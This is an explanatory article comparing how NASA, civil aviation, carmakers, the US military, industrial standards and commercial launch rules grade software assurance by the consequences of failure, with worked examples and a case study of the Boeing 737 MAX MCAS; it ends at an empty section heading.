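# Graded software safety requirements, from crewed spaceflight to prototypes

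## What it means to grade software assurance

Software assurance is the planned work that justifies confidence that software meets its safety requirements. It includes recording requirements, reviewing designs and code, testing, and having outsiders check the result. Safety standards for spacecraft, aircraft, cars, railways and medical devices require different amounts of this work for different programs. Engineers first ask what could happen if the software went wrong, assign it a level based on the answer, and then do the work required at that level. The general term for these levels is assurance levels, though each industry has its own names for them.

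NASA sorts its software into classes with different requirements. The flight software of Orion, a capsule for astronauts, belongs to Class A, the strictest. A script that estimates the performance of a conceptual spacecraft can belong to Class E, which is much less strict. NASA (2022) requires a Class A team to record its requirements, have peers review the work, test the code against the requirements and report how much of the code the tests reached. NASA's handbook on the classes allows engineers to develop the script at minimal cost, provided that nobody bases a decision about an operational system on it and that it plays no part in safety.

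### Hazards, faults and checks

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a presentation for a French cross-industry group on safety standards, gives the example of a car that loses its headlights. The loss harms nobody at noon, but on an unlit road at night the driver may be unable to stop safely. Severity is how bad the worst credible harm would be, in this case a fatal crash.

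Headlights can go out for two different reasons. A transistor in the lamp circuit may burn out, which is a random failure. It happens by chance in individual cars, and an engineer can estimate its rate from records of enough transistors. Or the program that controls the lamps may contain a mistake, such as a counter that overflows after 50 days without a restart and turns them off. This is a systematic fault, present from the factory in every car with that version of the program, and the lamps go out whenever a car meets the conditions. A backup computer protects the driver against the burnt-out transistor but not against the counter, because a second copy of the program overflows in the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error", which can cause a failure but does not count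 as one.

Suppose the requirements for the car state that the lamps must come back within two seconds of a computer restart. Verification means checking that the software meets its stated requirements, so a tester restarts the computer and times the lamps. Validation means checking that those requirements are right for the real use. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 55 metres without lamps in two seconds, so a validator might well reject the requirement even though the software meets it.

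Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. An author who misread a requirement while writing the code will probably misread it again while writing the test. The most demanding form is independent verification and validation (IV&V), which NASA defines as checking by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers.

### Why standards grade the work and not the failure rate

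A regulator can ask a transistor maker for a failure rate, and the maker can measure one. It makes sense to ask a software developer for one too, even though software does not wear out and each of its answers is either right or wrong. Its inputs are unpredictable, so a faulty program gives wrong answers at unpredictable times, and those errors occur at some rate over long use. Asking for a rate becomes a problem when the rate has to be very low.

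If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure, in tests that represent real use, is e^(−λT). If it does so, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a failure-free run of that length would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T. A thousand failure-free hours therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one failure in 333 hours. Civil aviation's target for catastrophic failures is on the order of one per billion flight hours. Showing that a program meets it takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines running in parallel. One failure along the way raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours, provided the code isn't changed. A repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking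 the count starts again after one.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes this case by calculating how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow for more than ten. They assume that each input has the same small chance of triggering a failure, which makes the times between failures follow an exponential distribution. This assumption is optimistic, because a chance that varied over the mission would require still more testing.

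Butler and Finelli then tried the obvious ways around this problem, such as fitting a curve to the falling failure rate as testers find and remove bugs, and extrapolating from it. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming the curve was correct, they found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

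Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority result. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and testers who took that as proof of independence would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

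In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how confident a person should be in a program that has just run for t₀ hours without failing. For someone with no prior opinion, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and an even chance of a billion more requires a billion hours without failure. The result assumes that the tests represent real use and that failures arrive as a Poisson process, that is, at random and at a constant average rate.

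It also assumes an observer who starts out ignorant. Someone with good reason to trust the program beforehand would probably need less testing, but the reason has to be very good. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours and is willing to test for a thousand. Such an observer more or less has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

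Graded assurance depends on something like the assumption that the way a team built software can justify believing it is reliable enough. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n projects that used it. If we knew nothing about the method's success rate beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone established that the old ones succeeded. A mathematical proof of correctness does not remove the doubt either, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong.

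In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by its message but denied ever having set this limit at a fixed number. Faster computers now let developers simulate far more hours of operation, but this raises doubts about the test rig and the method used to check millions of answers. The type of system also matters a good deal. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target if a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down.

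Testing can support more modest reliability targets. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the same rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free, representative demands would support that figure, which is a feasible test for a shutdown system that seldom has to act. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Because quantification will not always be practical, he expects no standard to make it an explicit objective. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control, comes close at its strictest level. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, it highly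 recommends statistical testing at that level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The overall position is roughly Littlewood's in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

That leaves the development work itself to regulate. The FAA reasons that exhaustive testing of complex systems is either impossible, because nobody can list all the possible states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may therefore rely on what it calls development assurance, with a rigour that depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. The reasoning is that systematic faults come from people's mistakes in requirements, design and code, so more checking at each of those steps should leave fewer faults.

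Littlewood and Strigini were scathing about DO-178, aviation's software standard. In their reading, a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers thought this a caricature. Others have used the pair's own arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate the number, regulators were right to certify without it. Both camps can accept the calculation, but they disagree about whether good practice deserves the trust that regulators place in it, which depends on how well assured software has performed in service.

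The critics do have a point, because a level is best read as a statement of how much care the developers took. As Quéré and Baufreton observe, most of the requirements in these standards bear on safety only indirectly. An assessor can confirm that a review took place, or that the tests exercised a given share of the code, but neither fact measures safety. Littlewood and Strigini also object that finding and removing faults is evidence that the software may have none left, but not evidence for some particular small failure rate. Standards that pair each level with a rate confuse the two.

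### Why not treat all software as critical

Even if more care means fewer faults, cost is the most obvious reason not to apply the strictest level to all software. Quéré and Baufreton rank the effort at aviation's levels as about equal for A and B, much lower for C, and much lower again for D. *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder, 2014), written at the engineering company Siemens, describes an assessment effort that keeps growing as systems become more complex, while manufacturers want to spend less and reach the market sooner.

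Software assurance is limited by people as well as money. Independent checking needs people who understand the system but did not build it, and there are never many of them. An expert who spends a week checking a file converter has a week less for the software that decides when a crew should abort a launch.

Strict assurance rules also slow learning. Littlewood and Strigini mention space projects that flew relatively old computers, with little memory and low speed, partly because certifying components took so long. Newer machines might have let the programmers use more modern methods, so the caution may also have made the software less safe. Delay defeats the purpose of rapid prototyping, which NASA recommends as a way for customers to find out whether the requirements are right. A team that had to document and review a throwaway program to Class A rules would discover a wrong requirement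 months later, when more of the design depended on it.

### The names of the levels

The industries settled on their scales separately, and the scales do not run in the same direction.

| Field | Name of the grade | Strictest | Least strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Software class | A | E for engineering software (F covers business and office systems) |
| Civil aviation | Development assurance level (DAL) | A | E, which carries no requirements |
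| Cars | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | D | A (below it is QM, ordinary quality management) |
| Industrial control and railways | Safety integrity level (SIL) | 4 | 1 |
| Medical devices | Software safety class | C | A |

"Level A" software is thus the most heavily checked code on an airliner, but the least heavily checked code with a safety rating in a car. Reversing one scale does not convert it into the other, because carmakers attach the level to an individual safety requirement, while most other industries grade the software on a computer as a whole. A single computer in a car can therefore have a mixture of levels. Quéré and Baufreton spoke for a group that included experts from Airbus, Renault, Alstom and the French nuclear safety institute. Even that group listed as an open question whether the top level in aviation gives the same confidence as SIL 4 or ASIL D.

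## How a level is assigned from the consequences of failure

To choose a level for a program, an engineer starts with what the program does, before looking at any code. In a hazard analysis, the engineer asks what would happen if each function stopped, gave a wrong result or started when it shouldn't, and traces each case through to the people it could hurt. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a hazard analysis for automatic lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The analysts listed 24 functions of the system, looked for ways each could go wrong, and identified five hazards. In one, the system steers the car out of its lane. Another includes cases where the driver and the system each leave the steering to the other.

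The engineer then rates each hazard and looks up the level in a table. All the industries rate how bad the harm would be, but they disagree about whether the level should also drop when people are seldom in danger or when somebody could step in and prevent the harm.

### Aviation: severity

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of every cockpit display. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits how often each may occur. Industry guidelines that the FAA recognises assign a development assurance level (DAL) to each class.

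| Class | Typical effects | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or pilots too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries, or a significant increase in the pilots' workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
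| Minor | Some discomfort, or slightly more work for the pilots | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours for all systems. They guessed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours. The FAA still treats the limits as approximate, and for the two most severe classes of failure it can accept a calculated value three times the limit.

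Engineers use these probabilities mainly for hardware, while for software they do the development work required for its letter. For hardware, the FAA also requires designers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic.

Aviation's scheme depends on severity alone, but severity often depends on how the pilots respond. A runaway motor that pushes the nose down is a nuisance if the pilots switch it off and fatal if they don't. To count on the pilots, a manufacturer must verify that the aircraft warns them, that they will recognise the warning, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the task doesn't overload the pilots, the analysis may assume they respond successfully.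 A response that succeeds nine times in ten therefore counts the same as one that practically never fails, if reviewers accept both.

Losing the warning is also rated as a major failure condition unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the probability of the failure and the loss of its warning occurring together must meet the one-in-a-billion limit.

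### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It has three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and not how often the failure happens.
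- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It measures whether the driver or others nearby could still avoid the harm.

A hazard rated zero on any scale gets no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). NHTSA reproduces the table used to classify all other hazards, in which QM stands for ordinary quality management.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
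|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut is to add the digits of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step down on any scale therefore lowers the level by one, whether the carmaker shows that drivers can more easily avoid the harm or makes the crash less deadly.

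In one of NHTSA's examples, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour on a divided highway when its lane centring no longer steers enough, and the car hits a solid object beside the road. The crash could kill, which makes it S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time driving in these conditions, which makes it E4. The driver is not paying attention and cannot take over in time, which makes it C3. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. If the driver could easily take over (C1), the same failure would be ASIL B.

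Much therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the driver. Carmakers expect drivers to keep watching the road when a car steers and controls its own speed, but there are many reports of drivers who do not. The NHTSA analysts cite one study in which distracted drivers began steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers 23 metres in the shorter time and 333 metres in the longer one. The analysts rated attentive and inattentive drivers separately. They always chose C3 for cars that need no driver, because such a car may have no steering wheel.

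An analyst repeats the rating for many situations and keeps the worst result. NHTSA used 48 situations, which combined different speeds, types of road, manoeuvres and the presence of pedestrians. The same hazard can get different levels depending on which system causes it. A sideways pull on a car may get a higher level when faulty steering causes it than when faulty brakes do, because with faulty brakes the analyst assumes that the driver can still steer.

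Critics worry that this method can classify a deadly hazard as an ordinary quality problem. Suppose a driver leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a tight exit ramp, and its radar stops detecting the car in front. A collision could kill (S3), but cars are seldom on such ramps (E2), and an analyst might assume that the driver will simply brake (C1). These ratings add up to 6, which gives QM. A worse situation elsewhere may still raise the final level, but in this one, two low estimates offset the highest severity rating. The driver's ability to cope is especially hard to estimate because it depends on warnings and controls that engineers often have not yet designed when they assign the ASIL. A cautious analyst would assume the worst wherever evidence is missing. Doing this on every scale amounts to using aviation's method, which some carmakers consider too costly.

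### The US military: severity and control

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, dates from 2012, and the edition now in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a first set of changes. Engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability for hardware, but for software they replace the probability with how much control the program has, because they cannot derive a probability for a new program from past failure data.

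Accidents fall into four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The loss of a $15 million unmanned aircraft in an empty desert is therefore catastrophic. Critical accidents include those that could cause permanent partial disability or losses of at least $1 million. Marginal accidents could make someone miss at least a day of work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less severe is negligible.

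Engineers then choose one of five control categories. The row and column together give a software criticality index, from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing and nobody else can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
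| 3. Redundant and fault tolerant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and runs in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it may skip analysing the code, and at index 3 it may also skip analysing the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed the rating.

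A team can leave some of the work its level requires undone, but it must record the software's resulting contribution to risk. If it skips tasks at index 1, it must record that contribution as high, and the programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. The recorded risk is serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4.

Assigning a control category also involves guesswork. Sharing control with a person is not always safer than leaving it to the machine. Pilots, for example, have misunderstood what their autopilot was doing. Engineers must also judge whether safeguards are independent, sometimes before the design is more than a sketch. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says that the military standard gives little detail on what to do about risks of different sizes, and recommends borrowing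 from the car standard to fill the gap.

### Industry: the risk reduction needed

IEC 61508 assigns a level based on how much a protective function must reduce the risk of a dangerous industrial process. Suppose a chemical tank overheats once every ten years and would explode each time without protection. If the company will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the protection may fail at most once in every 2,000 times the tank overheats. This is a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, which falls under safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

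| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The probability of failure per demand applies to functions that seldom have to act, which HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, takes to mean no more than once a year. Functions that act more often, or that control the process all the time, have a limit on failures per hour instead. An emergency shutdown usually belongs to the first group and a motor's speed controller to the second.

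For the same tank and program, the level depends heavily on which other safeguards the company counts and how often it will tolerate an explosion. If the tank has a mechanical relief valve that works 99 times in 100, the software only has to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of 20, and SIL 1 is enough. If the company tolerates only one explosion in 200,000 years and has no relief valve, the software needs SIL 4.

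Severity affects which SIL is assigned through the accident frequency that the company is willing to tolerate, which should be lower for an explosion that would kill fifty people than for one that would injure a single worker. The finished SIL involves only the probability of failure, so Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* fairly describes it as one-dimensional, whereas an ASIL has three variables.

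Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a safety-equipment maker's guide to the related standard for machinery, gives the hourly failure ranges for SIL 1 to 3 as limits on random hardware failures. The SIL 3 limit of less than one failure in ten million hours therefore does not apply to the software, which only gets the development work for that level.

### Commercial launches: danger to the public

The rule 14 CFR 450.141 requires companies that launch or land spacecraft under a US licence to list all software and data that could endanger the public, whether by working as intended, working wrongly or not working. They must then rate each item by the severity of the hazard and the software's degree of control over it. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) explains how to comply and defines degree of control as the item's importance in the chain of events that causes or prevents the harm.

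This gives designers three ways to reduce the risk from software. They can make the accident less severe, give the software less control over it, or verify and validate that the software controls it correctly. A lower estimate of how often the program fails is not among them. The FAA accepts five methods for setting the criticality:

- The company can treat everything as most critical. It works out which item is the most critical and develops all its safety-related software to the standard that this item needs.
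- It can sort software into safety-critical, support-critical and non-critical, following a standard for the systems that end the flight of a rocket that strays. This suits vehicles on which that system contains the only safety-related software.
- It can use the control categories in *MIL-STD-882E*, with the severity table rewritten to cover harm to the public.
- It can use similar categories from a NASA guidebook, which also take into account how complex the system is and how quickly it must respond.
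- It can count how many independent faults it would take to cause harm. If one software fault is enough, the system is "zero fault tolerant".

A company that treats all its software as most critical does not have to defend the rating of each item. The FAA warns that companies may find this approach overly conservative. It probably makes most sense for a vehicle with little software, where the extra development work may take less effort than the analysis.

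Counting faults also works for software that only informs people. The FAA calls such software "critical informational" if it can display a false position that the operator has no way of noticing, and "informational" if the operator could readily see that the figure is wrong. The rating depends on what else the operator can see, so another engineer could change it by adding or removing an instrument elsewhere in the control room.

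### One valve, four answers

Suppose a program controls the valve that lets air out of an airliner's cabin, and it opens the valve fully at 12,000 metres. Assume that several passengers die unless someone closes the valve, and that the aircraft spends most of its time high enough for this to happen. Only the aviation scheme would apply to a real airliner, but the other three can be tried on the same example. For the SIL, assume that the operator tolerates one such accident in 200 million flight hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

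If nobody can close the valve, the software gets the strictest level in all four schemes. In aviation the failure condition is catastrophic, so the software is DAL A. In the car scheme the hazard is rated S3, E4 and C3, which together give ASIL D. In the military scheme the accident is catastrophic and the software is autonomous, which gives index 1. In the SIL scheme, every dangerous failure of the controller leads to an accident, so the controller may fail dangerously no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, which is SIL 4. The aviation design would still be unacceptable if a single failure could open the valve, however carefully the team wrote the software.

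Adding an alarm and a switch on a separate circuit would let the pilots close the valve and descend. Passengers would suffer, and some would be injured, but nobody would die. If the reviewers accept that the pilots will act in time, the condition drops to major and the software to DAL C. If the car analyst rates the situation as normally controllable (C2), the result is ASIL C. If the pilots fail one time in ten, the controller is allowed to fail ten times as often as before, which gives SIL 3. The military index stays at 1, because a catastrophic accident gets the strictest index whether the software is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Only several independent safeguards would bring it down to 2.

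In a third hypothetical case, there is again no switch, but an open valve is dangerous in only one flying hour out of 150. During the other 149 hours, the crew would notice an open valve and stay low. Exposure falls to E2, which gives ASIL B. The controller may fail 150 times as often as in the first case, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is SIL 2. The aviation and military levels do not change, because neither scheme lowers a level for rare exposure.

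| Scheme | Nobody can close the valve | Pilots have an alarm and a switch | No switch, but danger is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DAL A | DAL C | DAL A |
| Cars | ASIL D | ASIL C | ASIL B |
| US military | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 1 |
| Industry | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |

The results for the pilots' switch rest on inconsistent assumptions. The industrial calculation assumes that the pilots fail one time in ten, while the aviation analysis assumes that they respond successfully. A reviewer who believed the one-in-ten figure should not rely on the pilots in the aviation analysis, and the software would then move up two levels, back to DAL A.

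On a commercial spacecraft, the valve might get no level under the launch rule, because the rule protects the public, which does not include the people on board. The valve would get a level only if losing cabin pressure could also endanger the public, for instance by disabling a pilot who had to steer the vehicle away from a town.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The program worked as specified, but the specification was flawed, and so were the assumptions Boeing had used to rate the danger.

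Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The early version was meant for sharp turns at high speed. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when the nose angle and g-force were both high. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition. A false reading from one sensor could now activate MCAS, and the system could activate again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

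Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, and kept that class as the program's authority grew. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow the existing procedure for a runaway tail. Its simulator tests moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the accidents, that fault also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to make sense of all this at once, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

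Boeing had to show much less for a major condition than for a catastrophic one. A major condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 12 times a year in a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. A catastrophic condition may occur in the same fleet only once in about 800 years. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design that could fail because of one faulty sensor. The major rating allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor without analyzing in more detail how it might fail.

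According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator once took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence that the same failure could be major or catastrophic depending on a few seconds in the pilot's reaction time, but the rating was based only on the less severe case.

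Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, although they followed industry guidelines. Boeing and the regulator had considered a single sensor acceptable because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the other warnings pilots would face. The investigators also found failings in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause of the second crash. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

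The FAA also commissioned a joint technical review by NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself. The reviewers reported in October 2019 that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted for certification. Information about MCAS was scattered, and FAA staff knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. The reviewers also found that nobody had adequately checked and updated the key assumptions as the design changed. A better table of levels would not have prevented these problems, because they arose before anyone looked up a level.

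Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes reduce the software's control over the aircraft, which is a separate factor in the military scheme and the launch rule but not in aviation's scheme. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond. The FAA did so in its 2024 guidance, telling manufacturers to consult pilots and human-factors specialists and to consider what happens if the pilots respond wrongly or not at all. If the pilots may not react in time, the manufacturer must decide whether to change their task or the system. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the analysis may still assume that the pilots will respond correctly.

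## How NASA and ESA classify space software

NASA starts from the job the software does, whereas the schemes described so far start from an accident and work back to the software. Its software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2D, sorts software into six classes according to the mission, vehicle or office it serves. A separate safety standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, provides a yes-or-no test of whether software is safety-critical. A project needs both the class and the test result to know which requirements it has to meet.

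The directive took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027. NASA had not replaced it by early December 2026, when its online library of directives still listed the 2022 version.

### The six classes

NASA based its classes on five factors:

- how NASA uses the software
- how critical the system is to NASA's major programmes and projects
- how much people depend on the system
- how complex the system is to develop and operate
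- how much NASA has invested in it

The project manager chooses a class by comparing the software with written definitions, not by scoring these factors and adding them up, and picks the higher class if two seem to fit. The factors help to settle disagreements about the definitions, and NASA's chief engineer has the final say.

| Class | What it covers | Examples from NASA |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software needed to operate a crewed spacecraft, keep the crew alive or achieve the main goals of a crewed mission | Flight software of Orion and the Space Launch System rocket, the Human Landing System |
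| B | Software with the same importance to an uncrewed spacecraft, and software that controls NASA's large experimental aircraft | Flight software of the Chandra space telescope and the CloudSat and CALIPSO satellites |
| C | Mission support, secondary instruments, smaller aircraft and major test facilities | CubeSat missions, wind tunnel controls, simulators for testing flight software |
| D | Engineering tools, secondary science and small laboratories | Computer-aided design tools, problem-report databases |
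| E | Exploring design concepts, and minor analyses | File converters, programs that count lines of code |
| F | Business and office systems | Payroll, NASA's web portal |

Class A includes a good deal of ground software, such as the programs that flight controllers use to send commands to a crewed spacecraft. Some software that flies with a crew is not Class A. NASA's handbook gives the example of an iPod that an astronaut brings for personal use.

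Cost can also decide the class. NASA counts an experimental aircraft as large-scale if it will cost more than $250 million over its life. The autopilot of a large-scale aircraft is Class B, while that of a cheaper one is Class C, even if both carry two test pilots.

Class D also includes aircraft software whose failure would have only minor effects or none, which corresponds to aviation's levels D and E. NASA has 64 requirements for Class D, while aviation has none for level E.

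### Safety-critical software

Software is safety-critical if a hazard analysis shows that it does at least one of five things. NASA's handbook, quoting the safety standard, lists them as follows:

- It causes or contributes to a hazard.
- It controls a function that the analysis has linked to a hazard.
- It mitigates a hazard.
- It limits the damage if the hazardous event happens.
- It detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action.

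The test has no grades of severity, so a program that could injure one technician gets the same answer as one that could kill a whole crew, as long as the hazard analysis lists both dangers. Engineers do have to consider other protections, such as barriers and independent hardware, when they define the hazard.

Safety-critical software can be any class from A to D, but no lower. For example, a program that runs a laser in a small research laboratory is Class D because the laboratory is not a major facility. If the program also keeps the laser off while the door is open, it is safety-critical, and its team must meet the same requirements for testing and complexity as the team that writes safety-critical code for Orion.

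Tests must achieve 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. NASA recommends that someone other than the developer design and run these tests. For software in classes A to D generally, the project must measure how much of the code its tests reach, and the manager must act on any gap. A gap can mean that a test is missing, that the requirements omit something essential the code does, that the code is useless, or that the code runs only in another configuration of the system.

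The second limit is a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a function's code. It equals E − N + 2 for a function drawn as a flow chart with N boxes and E arrows. Code that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1 and each two-way choice adds 1, so the limit allows 14 two-way choices. A function within the limit is easier to test and maintain, but testing it in full may still be hard because 14 choices in a row can combine in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways.

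NASA also has twelve rules for how safety-critical software must behave:

- It starts and restarts in a known safe state.
- It moves safely between all its predefined states.
- When it terminates something, it does so in a known safe state.
- An operator needs at least two independent actions to override one of its functions.
- It rejects commands that arrive out of order if carrying them out could cause a hazard.
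- It detects accidental changes to its memory and recovers to a known safe state.
- It checks the integrity of its inputs and outputs.
- It checks that the necessary conditions hold before it carries out a safety-critical command.
- No single software event or action can start a hazard that the analysis has identified.
- It responds to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent the hazardous event.
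- It handles errors.
- It can put the system into a safe state.

Some of these rules are harder to follow than they look. A malfunctioning satellite can usually turn its solar panels to the sun and wait for instructions, but a lander 50 metres above the Moon cannot simply stop, so its engineers have to define a safe state for each phase of the flight.

The twelve rules also apply to mission-critical software, whose failure could keep a mission from meeting its main objectives without hurting anyone. A Mars probe's software may therefore have to reject commands that arrive in the wrong order, even though nobody is on board. The limits on coverage and complexity apply only to safety-critical code.

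### The requirements for each class

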